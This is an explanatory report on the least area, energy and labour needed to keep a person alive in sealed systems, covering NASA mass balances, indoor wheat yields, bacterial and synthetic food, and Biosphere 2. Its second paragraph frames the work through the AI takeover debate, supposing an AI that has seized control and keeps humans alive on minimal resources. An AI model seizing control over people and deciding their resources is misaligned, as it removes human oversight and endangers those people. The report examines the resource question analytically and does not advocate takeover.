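# Closed ecological life-support systems and the minimum cost of keeping humans alive

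## What a person needs each day and what a closed system must replace

A closed ecological system is a sealed space in which living things recycle matter, while energy and information pass in and out. When people live inside one and depend on it for air, water and food, it is a closed ecological life-support system. Research groups in the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan, Europe and China have built such systems since the 1960s, mostly to prepare for space travel. A crew on Mars would have no breathable air outside, and all its supplies would have to come from Earth by rocket.

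The same experiments help estimate what resources each person would need if Earth's biosphere stopped making oxygen, cleaning water and growing food, or if people had to live apart from it in the care of an agent that wanted to use as little as possible. This matters to the debate about AI takeover because some writers argue that a powerful AI system that had seized control could keep some humans alive with almost no resources. Whether they are right about the resources depends partly on quantities that engineers and biologists have been measuring for decades, such as square metres of crops, watts of light and hours of work.

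### One person's day

Raymond Wheeler is a plant scientist at NASA's Kennedy Space Center. In a lecture on life support, Wheeler (2022), in *Bioregenerative Life Support for Sustainability in Space*, gives the daily balance for one person that NASA's engineers drew up when they were designing a space station:

| Goes in | kg a day | Comes out | kg a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.83 | Carbon dioxide | 1.00 |
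| Food, dry | 0.62 | Solids in urine, faeces and sweat | 0.11 |
| Water for drinking and food | 3.56 | Water, all kinds | 29.95 |
| Water for washing, laundry and flushing | 26.0 | | |
| Total | 31.0 | Total | 31.0 |

Water makes up about 95 per cent of the mass a person uses each day, and most of it never enters the body. *Regenerative Life Support* (Atwater, 1996) lists 12.47 kg for laundry, 5.44 kg for showers, 5.44 kg for dishes and only 1.61 kg for drinking. A crew can do without much of the washing. The International Space Station has no washing machine, and *Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions* (Ewert and Stromgren, 2019) calculates that a habitat like it needs about 5 kg of water per person per day.

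The body's own needs can be reduced much less. NASA's *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (2018), which analysts use as a common set of planning figures, assumes an 82 kg astronaut who consumes 0.82 kg of oxygen a day and breathes out 1.04 kg of carbon dioxide. For the same body with ninety minutes of daily exercise, Ewert and Stromgren give only slightly higher figures of 0.89 and 1.08 kg. In Wheeler's table, a person gives off about 0.4 kg more water a day than they take in, because the body makes water when it oxidises food.

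Food also carries energy, and it helps to express this as a rate. A diet of 2,500 kilocalories a day is a reasonable round figure for an adult. One kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, so

2,500 × 4,184 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 121 watts.

Astronauts need somewhat more. The standard in NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) is an average of 3,035 kilocalories a day, or 147 watts. Space Shuttle designers used a daily average of 131 watts and a sleeping rate of 88 watts, according to Ewert, Downs and Keener's *Developing a Daily Metabolic Rate Profile for Human Exploration Missions* (2021). Body size matters more than any of these differences. In NASA's model of astronauts on a full exercise programme, a person at the 5th percentile for size uses about 104 watts and one at the 95th uses about 189. Any cost that scales with food or oxygen could therefore nearly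 double depending on how large the people are.

### Matter goes round, energy goes through

Respiration takes sugar and oxygen and turns them into carbon dioxide and water, releasing energy. Photosynthesis is the same reaction run backwards, with light supplying the energy. Esposito, Tonietti and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating resource utilization and bioregenerative life support systems for sustainable space exploration*, write it in its standard form:

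6 CO₂ + 6 H₂O + light → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 O₂

A person who lived on nothing but glucose, the sugar in the equation, would need to eat about 670 grams a day to get 2,500 kilocalories. Burning that much would take about 720 grams of oxygen and produce about 990 grams of carbon dioxide and 400 grams of water. Plants could turn this carbon dioxide and water back into the same amounts of sugar and oxygen, and chemistry allows the cycle to repeat indefinitely without new matter. Real diets contain fat and protein, which shift the proportions, but the results are not far from NASA's figures for actual people.

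The 121 watts a person gets from food leave the body almost entirely as heat, which plants cannot use in place of light for photosynthesis. A system that is closed to matter must therefore still take in energy in a useful form, as sunlight or electricity, and release the same amount as waste heat, or it will warm up. One person in a perfectly insulated room of 50 cubic metres would heat the air by about 7 degrees an hour if all the body's heat went into the air.

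People usually produce less of the heat in a closed system than the equipment does. For twelve years NASA ran a sealed crop chamber at the Kennedy Space Center, the Biomass Production Chamber, with 20 square metres of growing area. Wheeler lists 96 sodium lamps of 400 watts each, or 38.4 kilowatts in total, and two 52-kilowatt chillers. Nearly all the electricity that goes into the lamps becomes heat inside the chamber. The plants store a few per cent of it in their tissues, which people or microbes later release as heat.

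A habitat must reject heat however well it recycles. NASA's planning document sorts habitats by how long they have to last, from about thirty hours up to a "permanent" class of about a billion years. A permanent habitat recycles all its waste, grows all its food and manufactures its own hardware, but it still needs equipment to reject heat.

### Machines and organisms

Engineers can recycle matter in a life-support system in two ways. Physicochemical life support uses machines and chemistry, and its food usually comes from outside. Bioregenerative life support uses plants, algae or microbes to make oxygen and food and to process waste.

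The space station is the standing example of the first kind. As Ewert and Stromgren describe it, an electric current splits water into oxygen, which the crew breathe, and hydrogen. A reactor then combines the hydrogen with exhaled carbon dioxide to recover some of the water:

4 H₂ + CO₂ → 2 H₂O + CH₄

Splitting enough water to supply one person's oxygen produces only enough hydrogen to react with little more than half of the carbon dioxide that person exhales. The station vents the rest of the carbon dioxide into space, along with the methane the reaction produces. Other machines recover about 99 per cent of the moisture in the air by condensing it and about 85 per cent of the water in urine by distilling it.

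On paper, this arrangement produces a small surplus, recovering 5.33 kg of water a day against a need of 5.03 kg. The extra water comes from moist food and wet wipes delivered to the station, and from the body, which makes water as it burns food. In practice, spacewalks, experiments, leaks and repairs use up the surplus, so the station still needs deliveries of water. It needs far larger deliveries of food, the largest remaining item, because its machines recycle air and water well but do not produce food. Ewert and Stromgren use a planning figure of 2.39 kg of food per person per day including packaging, or about 870 kg a year.

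Plants produce food and oxygen and remove carbon dioxide. They also clean water, since what evaporates from their leaves condenses nearly pure. A wheat plant releases oxygen for all the carbon it takes in, but much of that carbon ends up in straw and roots that people cannot eat. Unless microbes or an incinerator turn this waste back into carbon dioxide, the air slowly runs short of carbon dioxide for the next crop. Crops also need minerals, which the daily balance of a human body leaves out. Wheeler estimates that growing all of one person's calories takes about 90 kg of fertiliser a year, which someone must supply or recover from urine and crop waste.

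The two types overlap in practice. A sealed garden needs pumps, fans, condensers and usually lamps, so every bioregenerative system so far has included a lot of machinery. Mechanical systems have been used in space for longer than biological ones. Plant chambers have flown on the station, but Esposito and colleagues note that fully closed biological loops have run only in laboratories and test sites on Earth.

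### How to read a closure figure

Material closure is the share of the matter a crew uses that the system regenerates inside itself, as opposed to matter that comes from outside or out of a store. As a formula:

closure = 1 − (mass brought in or taken from stores ÷ total mass used)

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon*, report 98.2 per cent closure for Lunar Palace 1, a sealed facility in Beijing. A figure that high does not necessarily mean that the crew produced nearly all of their own food. Suppose a system serves one person at the rates in Wheeler's table and regenerates all the oxygen, three quarters of the food and 98.5 per cent of the water.

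| | Used, kg a day | Regenerated | Brought in, kg a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.83 | 100% | 0 |
| Food, dry | 0.62 | 75% | 0.16 |
| Water | 29.56 | 98.5% | 0.44 |
| Total | 31.0 | 98.1% | 0.60 |

Closure is still 98 per cent even though a quarter of the diet comes from outside, because the missing food weighs 160 grams and closure is calculated against a total of 31 kilograms. A system that recycled all its water and oxygen but grew no food would also score 98 per cent, because the entire dry diet weighs 0.62 kg, or 2 per cent of the total.

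The closure figure depends heavily on what the analyst counts. Leaving the washing water out of the table above lowers closure to about 96 per cent, and counting only oxygen and dry food lowers it to 89 per cent, although the garden and the imported food are the same in each case. A crew could also raise its closure by taking longer showers, provided the system recycled the water well. A closure figure is therefore informative only alongside separate shares for oxygen, water and food. The food share is usually the hardest to raise.

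In the example, the last two per cent is 0.6 kg a day for one person, which adds up to about 220 kg a year, or 6.6 tonnes over thirty years. An equal mass of residue has to leave the system or pile up inside it. This hardly matters on a mission of a few months, but people who live in the system permanently need somebody to maintain a supply line.

### Three senses of cost

Correct estimates of the cost of keeping a person alive can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, because "cost" can mean three things.

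The measured requirement is the area, energy or labour that a real facility used, such as the 38.4 kilowatts of lamps in NASA's crop chamber. An engineering estimate is the calculated area, energy or labour needed to do the same job with equipment available today, for example with modern LEDs in place of the sodium lamps. The physical limit is the least energy that thermodynamics and human metabolism allow, whatever the equipment. It must include the 121 watts in the food, because better lamps don't reduce the amount people need to eat, and the energy unavoidably lost in photosynthesis or any other way of making food.

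The first and last senses can give very different figures. By Wheeler's rule of thumb, about 20 square metres of crops make enough oxygen for one person. The chamber had that area, so it used 38.4 kilowatts of lamps to supply one person's oxygen, more than 300 times the roughly 121 watts that a human body runs on. Part of the gap comes from the biology of leaves and will remain, but part comes from the lamps and layout, which a later builder could change.

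A research facility therefore gives an upper limit on the growing area a person needs, but little information about the minimum. Its builders want to observe the system, vary the conditions and keep a margin in case a crop fails, so they have little reason to look for the smallest area on which a person could survive. If their crew stays healthy, the area was enough, but a smaller one might have been enough too. Wheeler's own material includes a fifteen-day test at NASA's Johnson Space Center in which 11 square metres of wheat made all the oxygen for one occupant, Nigel Packham. That is a little over half the area that the rule of thumb allows.

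An upper limit of this kind applies only to what the facility did. If a crew ate stored food, stayed only a few weeks, or relied on technicians outside to repair the pumps, the area inside was enough only for that stay with that help, and keeping the crew alive took more than the floor area suggests. The Johnson Space Center test showed that 11 square metres could supply one person's oxygen for fifteen days, but it did not show that this area could feed anyone. Wheeler estimates that a complete diet requires about 50 square metres.

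## Calculated limits: the least area and energy needed to feed one person

Only a few per cent of the electricity used to light a crop becomes food energy for the person who eats it. Supplying the 121 watts in a daily diet of 2,500 kilocalories therefore takes several thousand watts of electricity. Lamps used to waste most of the electricity they drew, but they have improved so much that most of the loss now occurs in the plant. For this reason, some engineers want to make food with bacteria or chemistry instead.

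### Lamps

Photosynthesis depends on how many photons a leaf absorbs, and the extra energy in a blue photon doesn't help the plant make more sugar. Growers therefore rate lamps by efficacy, the number of micromoles of usable photons emitted per joule of electricity. A micromole is about 6 × 10¹⁷ photons. Signify's *Philips expands GreenPower toplighting with new Performance & Elite* (2026) reports up to 4.2 micromoles per joule for the best lamp now on sale, and Fruit Logistica's *Hortilux* reports 4.1 for a competing lamp.

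Kusuma, Pattison and Bugbee (2020), in *From physics to fixtures to food*, calculate that a perfect lamp would emit 5.52 micromoles of red photons per joule of electricity, or 3.76 of blue, since blue photons carry more energy. Most crops need some blue light to stop them growing tall and thin. With nine red photons to every blue one, the limit is about 5.3 micromoles per joule, so a lamp with that mix and an efficacy of 4.2 already turns about 80 per cent of its electricity into light and has little room to improve. In 2014 the best LED lamps had an efficacy of 1.7, about the same as a good sodium lamp.

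The remaining losses occur in the power supply, the casing and the diodes, which are less efficient when they run hot or at high current. In 2020 Kusuma and colleagues calculated that a red and blue lamp using the best diodes then available could reach 4.1 if it had very good cooling and no protective cover. A humid crop chamber may need a cover to keep out moisture, which lowers that figure by about a tenth. Diodes are still improving slowly. Electronics360's *More light, greater efficiency, better growth* (2026) reports single LEDs at up to 4.9, though that figure may be for a far-red model, whose photons lie outside the range that growers usually count.

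### Wheat under bright light

Wheat is the crop with the best-documented limits. Bugbee and Salisbury (1988), in *Exploring the Limits of Crop Productivity*, first calculated how much plant material a mole of photons could make at best. In theory, a plant needs 8 photons to fix one molecule of carbon dioxide. The lowest number anyone had measured in an intact leaf was about 12.5, and only in air with very little oxygen, so they assumed 13. They also assumed that the leaves absorb 95 per cent of the light, that the plant keeps 75 per cent of the carbon after its own respiration, and that carbon makes up 40 per cent of its dry weight. A mole of carbon weighs 12 grams, so

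(1 ÷ 13) × 0.95 × 0.75 × 12 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 1.64 grams of dry matter per mole of photons.

That is about 13 per cent of the energy in the light.

They then tested how close a real crop could come. In chambers at Utah State University, they grew a short wheat with its roots in nutrient solution. They planted it at 2,000 plants per square metre, four to ten times the density in a field, and raised carbon dioxide to 1,200 parts per million, about three times the outdoor level. They ran three trials, lasting 24, 45 and 79 days, with a photon flux that ranged from 400 to 2,080 micromoles per square metre per second. In the longest trial, with the lamps on for 20 hours a day, the crop received between 35 and 150 moles of photons per square metre per day. The upper figure is about three times what a field typically receives.

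At the highest light, the wheat produced 138 grams of dry matter per square metre per day, of which 60 grams was grain. Growth was still rising with light at that point, but the share of light energy stored in the plant fell from over 10 per cent at low light to 7 per cent at high light. Bugbee and Salisbury think the share fell because the top leaves receive more light than they can use, while the lowest leaves barely receive enough to cover their own respiration.

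Straw and roots make up more than half of the plant's dry weight. Grain was 41 per cent of the dry weight at low light and 44 per cent at high light. Some of the grain's energy is also indigestible. Burning a gram of dry wheat releases about 18.8 kilojoules, but a person who eats it gets only about 15.5 kilojoules, or 3.7 kilocalories.

Combining the low-light result with the best lamp now on sale gives the following losses:

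| Stage | Joules left from 100 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 100 |
| Light from the lamp | 80 |
| Whole dry plant | 9 |
| Grain | 4 |
| Energy the eater can use | 3.3 |

### The area and power for one person

The electrical power that the lamps need to feed one person is

P = M ÷ (ε × y × e)

where M is the power in the diet, ε is the lamp's efficacy in moles per joule, y is the dry grain per mole of photons, and e is the usable energy in a gram of grain. In the low-light trial, y works out at about 0.50 grams, so

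P = 121 ÷ (0.0000042 × 0.50 × 15,500) ≈ 3,700 watts.

The area needed depends on how fast the grain grows. A person living on wheat alone needs about 676 grams of dry grain a day for 2,500 kilocalories. At a yield of 24 grams per square metre per day, that takes 28 square metres, and a diet of 2,800 kilocalories takes 32. About 30 square metres is therefore enough, provided the grower staggers the sowing so that some wheat is always ready to harvest. Interpolating between Bugbee and Salisbury's lowest and highest light levels suggests that a yield of 24 grams requires about 50 moles of photons per square metre per day. Supplying that light with the best lamp takes about 4 kilowatts per person.

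These engineering estimates cover only the lamps, not fans, pumps, cooling or milling, and they assume that every photon lands on the crop.

Later studies report lower yields. *Positive impact of hydroponics and artificial light on yield and quality* (Bassu, Eichelsbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes three indoor trials in Germany of Apogee, a dwarf wheat bred for NASA's chambers. The trials yielded 6.5, 10.5 and 13.6 tonnes of dry grain per hectare in 74 to 76 days. The highest-yielding trial had 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the others had ordinary air. In a rain-fed field in Sardinia, the same variety yielded 3.8 tonnes per hectare in 174 days.

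*Wheat yield potential in controlled-environment vertical farms* (Asseng, Guarin and colleagues, 2020) estimated yields for a building with ten stacked layers. The team scaled up an earlier experiment in which wheat ripened in 70 days under 20 hours of strong light a day. With five harvests a year, this gave 700 tonnes per hectare of land, about 220 times the world average for wheat fields. Two crop models gave a maximum of 1,940 tonnes, assuming continuous light, 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and plants that put 64 per cent of their weight into grain.

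Stacking crops in layers saves land but not electricity, because every layer needs its own lamps. To compare the studies, the next table gives yields per square metre of crop and assumes the 4.2-micromole lamp for all of them. The last row is a Soviet trial under xenon lamps. Bugbee and Salisbury describe it but say they could not fully evaluate it from the published reports.

| Wheat crop | Light, mol/m² a day | Dry grain, g/m² a day | Grain per mole, g | Area per person, m² | Lamp power per person, kW |
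|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugbee and Salisbury, lowest light | 35 | 17.5 | 0.50 | 39 | 3.7 |
| Bugbee and Salisbury, highest light | 150 | 60 | 0.40 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Bassu and colleagues, low yield | 34 | 8.8 | 0.26 | 77 | 7.2 |
| Bassu and colleagues, medium yield | 39 | 13.8 | 0.35 | 49 | 5.3 |
| Bassu and colleagues, high yield | 54 | 17.9 | 0.33 | 38 | 5.6 |
| Asseng and colleagues, scaled-up experiment | 101 | 17.8 | 0.18 | 38 | 10.5 |
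| Asseng and colleagues, modelled maximum | 164 | 49 | 0.30 | 14 | 6.2 |
| Soviet xenon trial | 520 | 77 | 0.15 | 9 | 12.6 |

Brighter light reduces the area needed. In Bugbee and Salisbury's chambers, going from the lowest to the highest light level cuts the area by about 70 per cent and raises the power by a quarter. The Soviet trial suggests that extreme levels are not worth the extra power, since it needs only slightly less area than their brightest chamber but nearly three times the power. Spreading the light thinly over a larger area saves electricity, but is worthwhile only until the extra floor, walls and pipes cost more than the power they save.

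At the world average yield of 3.2 tonnes per hectare a year, growing one person's wheat takes about 870 square metres of field, far more than even the largest area in the table. The field uses sunlight, so it needs no lamps.

Bugbee and Salisbury's grain yield of 60 grams a day is higher than the modelled maximum of 49, although grain made up a smaller share of their plants. They discarded the outer rows of each plot, which receive extra light from the side and yielded about 15 per cent more, and harvested only about a tenth of a square metre. Results from plots this small may still not hold for a large planting. For a builder today, the 5.6 kilowatts from the best German trial is a safer figure than 3.7.

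Heavier grains could still raise yields. Those in the best German trial weighed only 27 milligrams each, while field wheat with about a quarter fewer grains per square metre has reached 43. Bassu and colleagues estimate that grains of that weight would bring the indoor harvest to 21.9 tonnes per hectare, still well below the modelled maximum of about 35 tonnes of dry grain per layer and harvest. The heavier grains would also need more straw to support them and probably a longer season. Conversely, the long days that bring wheat to harvest sooner often reduce its yield, according to *The Impact of a Six-Hour Light–Dark Cycle on Wheat Ear Emergence*.

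Calculations based on light alone may also overestimate yields, because a plant can use sugar only as fast as it can move it and store it in grain, fruit or leaves. Meeuws, Heeling and colleagues (2025), in *Think sink, not source*, added this limit to a standard crop model and found that indoor lettuce and tomatoes are already close to it, so more light would do little without new varieties. Their result may not apply to wheat, which in Bugbee and Salisbury's trials responded to brighter light by growing more heads, up to 7,000 per square metre. Asseng's own group reviewed 171 publications on ten categories of crop for TUM's *Indoor Vertical Farming* and concluded that the potential productivity of such farms is unknown.

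The theoretical figures give a lower bound of about 1.4 kilowatts for growing one person's food as wheat. This assumes that the plant makes 1.64 grams of biomass per mole of photons and puts 64 per cent of its weight into grain, as in the model, and that a perfect red and blue lamp emits 5.3 micromoles of photons per joule. No existing wheat comes near that figure, which is still more than eleven times the power the body uses.

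A diet also needs more than wheat. Wheeler's estimate of 50 square metres for a complete diet is nearly twice the area for wheat at 24 grams a day. Commercial experience is also mostly with other plants. *Light Spectrum, Intensity, and Photoperiod Are Key for Production* notes that indoor farms mainly sell leafy vegetables, which supply few calories.

### Food from hydrogen

Some bacteria get energy by reacting hydrogen with oxygen, and use it to build their cells from carbon dioxide. Microbiologists first developed a way to produce food from them in 1965, and NASA soon tried it for use in space. In *Food in space from hydrogen oxidizing bacteria*, Alvarado, García Martínez and colleagues (2020) estimated how much electricity it would take to feed a crew of five this way. They work mainly at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research group that studies how people could eat if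 a catastrophe blocked the sun.

The process begins by splitting water with electricity. The hydrogen goes into a tank with oxygen, carbon dioxide, ammonia and minerals, where the bacteria multiply. A centrifuge separates them from most of the water, and a drier turns them into powder. The estimate for each step is:

| Step | Electricity, kWh per kg of dry bacteria |
|---|---|
| Splitting water | 19.4 |
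| Capturing carbon dioxide from the air | 1.45 |
| Running the tank | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Centrifuging | 0.02 to 0.76 |
| Drying | 4.4 to 10.3 |

A kilogram of the powder contains 5.56 kilowatt-hours of energy, so the estimated efficiency is between 15 and 21 per cent. Alvarado and colleagues use 18 per cent. Feeding five people an astronaut's diet of about 2,800 kilocalories a day takes 3.8 kilowatts, or 760 watts each. On 2,500 kilocalories, each person would need about 680 watts. The bacteria are more efficient than wheat because they keep about 36 per cent of the energy in the hydrogen, whereas wheat stores little more than a tenth of the energy in its light. People can also eat nearly all of the product, since the bacteria make no straw.

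By the same estimate, five people need a reactor of only 62 litres, so floor area hardly matters. Oxygen needs no additional power, because making food from carbon dioxide and water releases as much oxygen as a person uses to metabolize that food.

For comparison, Alvarado and colleagues give lamp-grown microalgae an efficiency of 4 per cent, which means 17.1 kilowatts for five people, or about 3.4 kilowatts each. This somewhat understates what algae can do, because 4 per cent is the middle of a range from 1 to 7.7, and the bottom of the range is based on an old type of lamp. With the best lamps, algae should come nearer the top, which would reduce the bacteria's advantage from more than four to one to a little over two to one.

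The figure for the bacteria may be slightly generous. It assumes 4.78 kilocalories per gram, although the same paper elsewhere uses 4 for protein and carbohydrate. At 4 kilocalories per gram, the efficiency drops to about 15 per cent and a 2,500-kilocalorie diet takes about 810 watts, which is still only a fifth of what wheat needs in the 30-square-metre example.

### Acetate and synthetic sugar

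Electricity can also feed microbes more directly. In microbial electrosynthesis, bacteria live as a film on an electrode, take electrons from it, and use them to turn carbon dioxide and water into acetic acid, the acid in vinegar:

2 CO₂ + 2 H₂O → CH₃COOH + 2 O₂

*Food production in space from CO2 using microbial electrosynthesis* (Alvarado, García Martínez and colleagues) estimates that 3.45 kilowatts could make enough acetic acid to match the calorie needs of five people. At an efficiency of 19.8 per cent, that is 690 watts per person, or about 610 watts for someone who needs 2,500 kilocalories a day.

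Most of the loss occurs in the cell. Each molecule of acetic acid takes eight electrons to make, and the calculation assumes the cell runs at 3 volts and 70 per cent of the electrons end up in the product. The energy stored in the acid corresponds to only about 1.1 volts. Separating the acid from the liquid then takes five kilograms of steam per kilogram of acid, and making that steam uses nearly as much energy as the acid contains.

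The third route uses no living things. *Chemical synthesis of food from CO2 for space missions and food resilience* (García Martínez, Alvarado and colleagues, 2021) describes a process that uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into formic acid, which is then converted to formaldehyde. Formaldehyde is poisonous, but its molecules can join into sugars through the formose reaction. The reaction also produces many sugars that people cannot digest, and with present chemistry only about 10 per cent of the original carbon ends up in digestible sugar.

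Glycerol, a sweet syrup already used in food, is a more promising product. The best route joins formaldehyde molecules into a simple three-carbon sugar and then adds hydrogen. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that it would keep 35 per cent of the carbon today and perhaps 68 per cent with better catalysts. It would turn between 10 and 21 per cent of the electricity into food energy, so feeding one person would take 580 to 1,210 watts. They excluded fats because earlier work had found that making them was feasible but too complex for a space mission.

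| Route | Electricity to food | Watts per person at 2,500 kcal | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp-grown microalgae | 4% | 3,000 | Working cultures; efficiency calculated |
| Hydrogen-oxidizing bacteria | 18% | 680 | Companies developing food; efficiency calculated |
| Acetic acid from electrosynthesis | 19.8% | 610 | Laboratory cells; food use only calculated |
| Glycerol from chemical synthesis | 10–21% | 580–1,210 | Separate steps; no pilot plant known in 2021 |

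These efficiencies come from adding up separate steps, some much more developed than others. The space station already splits water and captures carbon dioxide, and industry runs large fermentation tanks and can make formic acid from carbon dioxide. Laboratory electrosynthesis cells have run for hundreds of days, but over such periods they produced only 5 to 9 kilograms of acid per cubic metre a day. Alvarado and colleagues based their design on an experiment that briefly peaked at about 11.6. As of 2021, García Martínez and colleagues knew of no industrial or pilot plant that had made digestible food from carbon dioxide without organisms, although one firm, Air Company, claimed to have done it.

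All three estimates also come from the same research group, which wrote the papers mainly to compare launch mass and reused several assumptions. Their agreement on roughly 20 per cent is therefore weaker support than three independent results. The wheat figures come from actual crops, although the calculation uses a lamp newer than most of the trials.

### Whether people could live on it

None of these products could be anyone's whole diet. The bacteria are about half protein, so 2,500 kilocalories of them would contain about 260 grams of protein a day. Alvarado and colleagues put a suitable intake for astronauts at 80 to 120 grams, which would limit the bacteria to between 30 and 45 per cent of the calories. Processing must also remove much of their nucleic acid, which the body turns into uric acid, a cause of gout. Taste may be a smaller problem. The Finnish company Solar Foods describes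 its bacterial powder, Solein, as looking and tasting like wheat flour.

Acetic acid is much less suitable. Supplying a day's calories would take about 700 grams of it, the amount in some 14 litres of ordinary vinegar. It could be at most an ingredient in people's food, though it could perhaps feed other organisms.

Glycerol could supply more. García Martínez and colleagues report that people can safely take up to about 5 grams per kilogram of body weight a day, which would cover about 70 per cent of an average person's calories or half of an astronaut's. A small number of people react badly to it. Glycerol contains no protein, vitamins, minerals or essential fats, and the paper leaves designing a complete diet to later research.

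Suppose a person gets 40 per cent of their calories from bacteria, 40 per cent from glycerol and 20 per cent from crops grown under lamps, with small supplements for any missing nutrients. If the crops were wheat, the diet would provide about 125 grams of protein a day, slightly above the astronauts' range. The glycerol would stay within the safe dose for a 70-kilogram adult. The bacteria would need about 270 watts of electricity, the glycerol 230 to 480 and the crops 740 to 1,120. The total is between about 1.2 and 1.9 kilowatts, and the crops would use roughly 60 per cent of it to supply a fifth of the calories.

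## A crewed experiment in sunlight: Biosphere 2

Growing crops in sunlight could in principle avoid most of the electricity counted so far. Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building near Oracle, Arizona, tested this with two crews in the early 1990s. A private company, Space Biospheres Ventures, designed and built it between 1984 and 1991. Most of the money came from a firm owned largely by the investor Edward Bass, according to Allen and Nelson's *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)* (1999).

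Mark Nelson, a member of the first crew, lists the project's aims in *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2* (Nelson, 2018). The builders wanted a laboratory for studying ecosystems, practice in making small biospheres for space, new recycling methods and a place to teach ecology. None of these aims required the smallest building that could keep eight people alive.

### The building

More than half of the floor area was used for neither farming nor housing. The areas below come from Silverstone and Nelson's *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (1996), and the last column shows the area per person for the first crew of eight.

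| Part | Area, m² | Per person, m² |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | 2,000 | 250 |
| Living quarters | 1,000 | 125 |
| Rainforest | 2,000 | 250 |
| Savannah, marsh and ocean | 2,500 | 313 |
| Desert | 1,400 | 175 |
| Two expandable air chambers | 3,600 | 450 |
| Total | 12,500 | 1,563 |

Other descriptions put the total at 1.28 hectares, or 1,600 square metres per person.

Laminated glass on a steel frame enclosed the top, and a stainless steel liner ran under the soil. *Biosphere 2 engineering design* (Dempster, 1999) describes the pressure problem created by sealing a building this size. Air expands as it warms, and in a rigid box the pressure would have swung by about 5,000 pascals either way, or roughly half a tonne on every square metre of glass. The builders therefore connected the building to two round tanks, called lungs. Each had a flexible membrane roof that rose as the air expanded and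 sank as it contracted. Blowers above the membranes offset their weight, so the pressure inside stayed close to the pressure outside and little air leaked through any remaining holes.

The building leaked about 10 per cent of its air a year. The staff confirmed this by releasing a tracer gas inside and measuring how fast its concentration fell. Earlier Soviet and American chambers had leaked between 1 and 10 per cent a day, according to Nelson, Dempster and colleagues (1994), in *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System*.

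An energy centre outside held generators, boilers and chillers. It supplied electricity by cable, and hot and cold water through closed pipes that ran to large fans. Each day, 20,000 to 40,000 litres of moisture from the plants condensed on the cold pipes and went back to the crops. The crew's drinking water was a small part of this flow.

Eight people lived inside from 26 September 1991 to 26 September 1993, though outside staff had to add oxygen after sixteen months. Staff then spent about five months making changes, and a second crew of seven entered in March 1994 for a planned ten and a half months. Ownership of the project changed in June, and the new managers ended the closure on 6 September.

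### What the farm produced

The farm had a small orchard and eighteen plots of about 93 square metres each, two of them rice paddies. More rice and fruit grew in the basement. Each plot produced three or four crops a year in soil fertilised with plant waste, manure and treated sewage. The crew also kept goats and chickens and, in the first year, pigs. The animals ate mostly greens and other plant matter that people could not eat, and supplied about 140 kilocalories per person per day.

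Over the two years, the farm produced about 12.4 tonnes of food. Silverstone and Nelson, who both lived in the building during the first closure, calculate that this provided 1,823 kilocalories per person per day. Sweet potatoes contributed 494 kilocalories, rice, wheat and sorghum together 382, and bananas 220. The crew each ate an average of 2,216 kilocalories a day, so the farm covered about four fifths of their diet. They lost weight, mainly in the first six months.

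The remaining fifth came from seed stock and from crops that workers had grown and stored in the building before closure, according to the Biosphere Foundation's *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (2014). For eight people over two years, that fifth was about 2.3 million kilocalories, the energy in about 620 kilograms of dry wheat. The two-year count therefore excludes some of the food that the same land produced for the crew.

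The farm also produced less food in the second year than in the first, which the average does not show. Nelson and colleagues list a harvest of 6.6 tonnes for the first year, which leaves about 5.8 tonnes for the second. The grain harvest fell by half, from 440 to 218 kilograms, while the crew's intake rose from about 2,125 to 2,308 kilocalories a day. Multiplying each year's crops by Silverstone and Nelson's calorie values suggests that the farm covered about 90 per cent of the diet in the first year and about three quarters in the second. Two years were too short to show whether production would have recovered or declined further.

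Light was the main limit. On average, only 40 to 50 per cent of the sunlight got past the glass and its frame to the plants, and both winters were unusually cloudy. Outdoors, crops would have received about 17 moles of usable photons per square metre per day in December 1991 and 54 in June 1992. Silverstone and Nelson compare three crops each of wheat and sweet potato grown under different light. The last column gives the area that would supply 2,500 kilocalories a day at each crop's yield if the land were never idle.

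| Crop | Light, mol/m² a day | Yield, kg/m² | Area per person, m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 6.4 | 0.04 | 2,000 |
| Wheat | 10.5 | 0.09 | 1,200 |
| Wheat | 16.4 | 0.24 | 390 |
| Sweet potato | 7.0 | 1.26 | 340 |
| Sweet potato | 14.6 | 1.80 | 270 |
| Sweet potato | 22.7 | 2.88 | 120 |

Wheat needed only a fifth of the area when it had two and a half times as much light. Six crops are too few to separate the effect of light from those of season and disease, but the difference between species was large enough that sweet potatoes in the dimmest conditions did slightly better than wheat in the brightest.

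Pests reduced the harvest further. Broad mites, which rarely trouble field crops, thrived in the warm enclosure and damaged potatoes, beans and peppers. The crew could not use ordinary pesticides because the poison would have stayed in their air and water. They sprayed vegetable oil, which killed mites only on contact and attracted cockroaches that ate holes in the leaves. They also released six species of predatory mite during the closure, but none maintained its population. Root worms and a soil fungus also spread, and gases harmed the rice when they built up in paddies that the crew had kept flooded too long.

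During the second year, each person worked an average of 66 hours a week, according to Allen and Nelson, and spent about 29 of those hours farming, tending animals, processing food and cooking.

### The second crew

Before the second closure, staff added lamps over the most shaded plots, planted more of the basement and brought in new crop varieties. They also released toads and geckos to eat the cockroaches. Dempster estimates that the lamps added about 5 moles of photons per square metre per day. Supplying that much light to the whole farm with good sodium lamps would take almost 10 kilowatts per person. The actual lamps covered only part of the farm and ran mainly in cloudy weather.

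Allen and Nelson report that the second crew produced enough food for themselves, but they give no harvest figures. Both also had a stake in the project, Allen as its inventor and Nelson as a member of the first crew. The second crew had easier conditions than the first. Seven people shared the farm instead of eight, which gave each of them about 286 square metres, not counting the new planting space. They also left before winter, which had been the first crew's hardest season, so a full year would have been a better test.

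### Area per person

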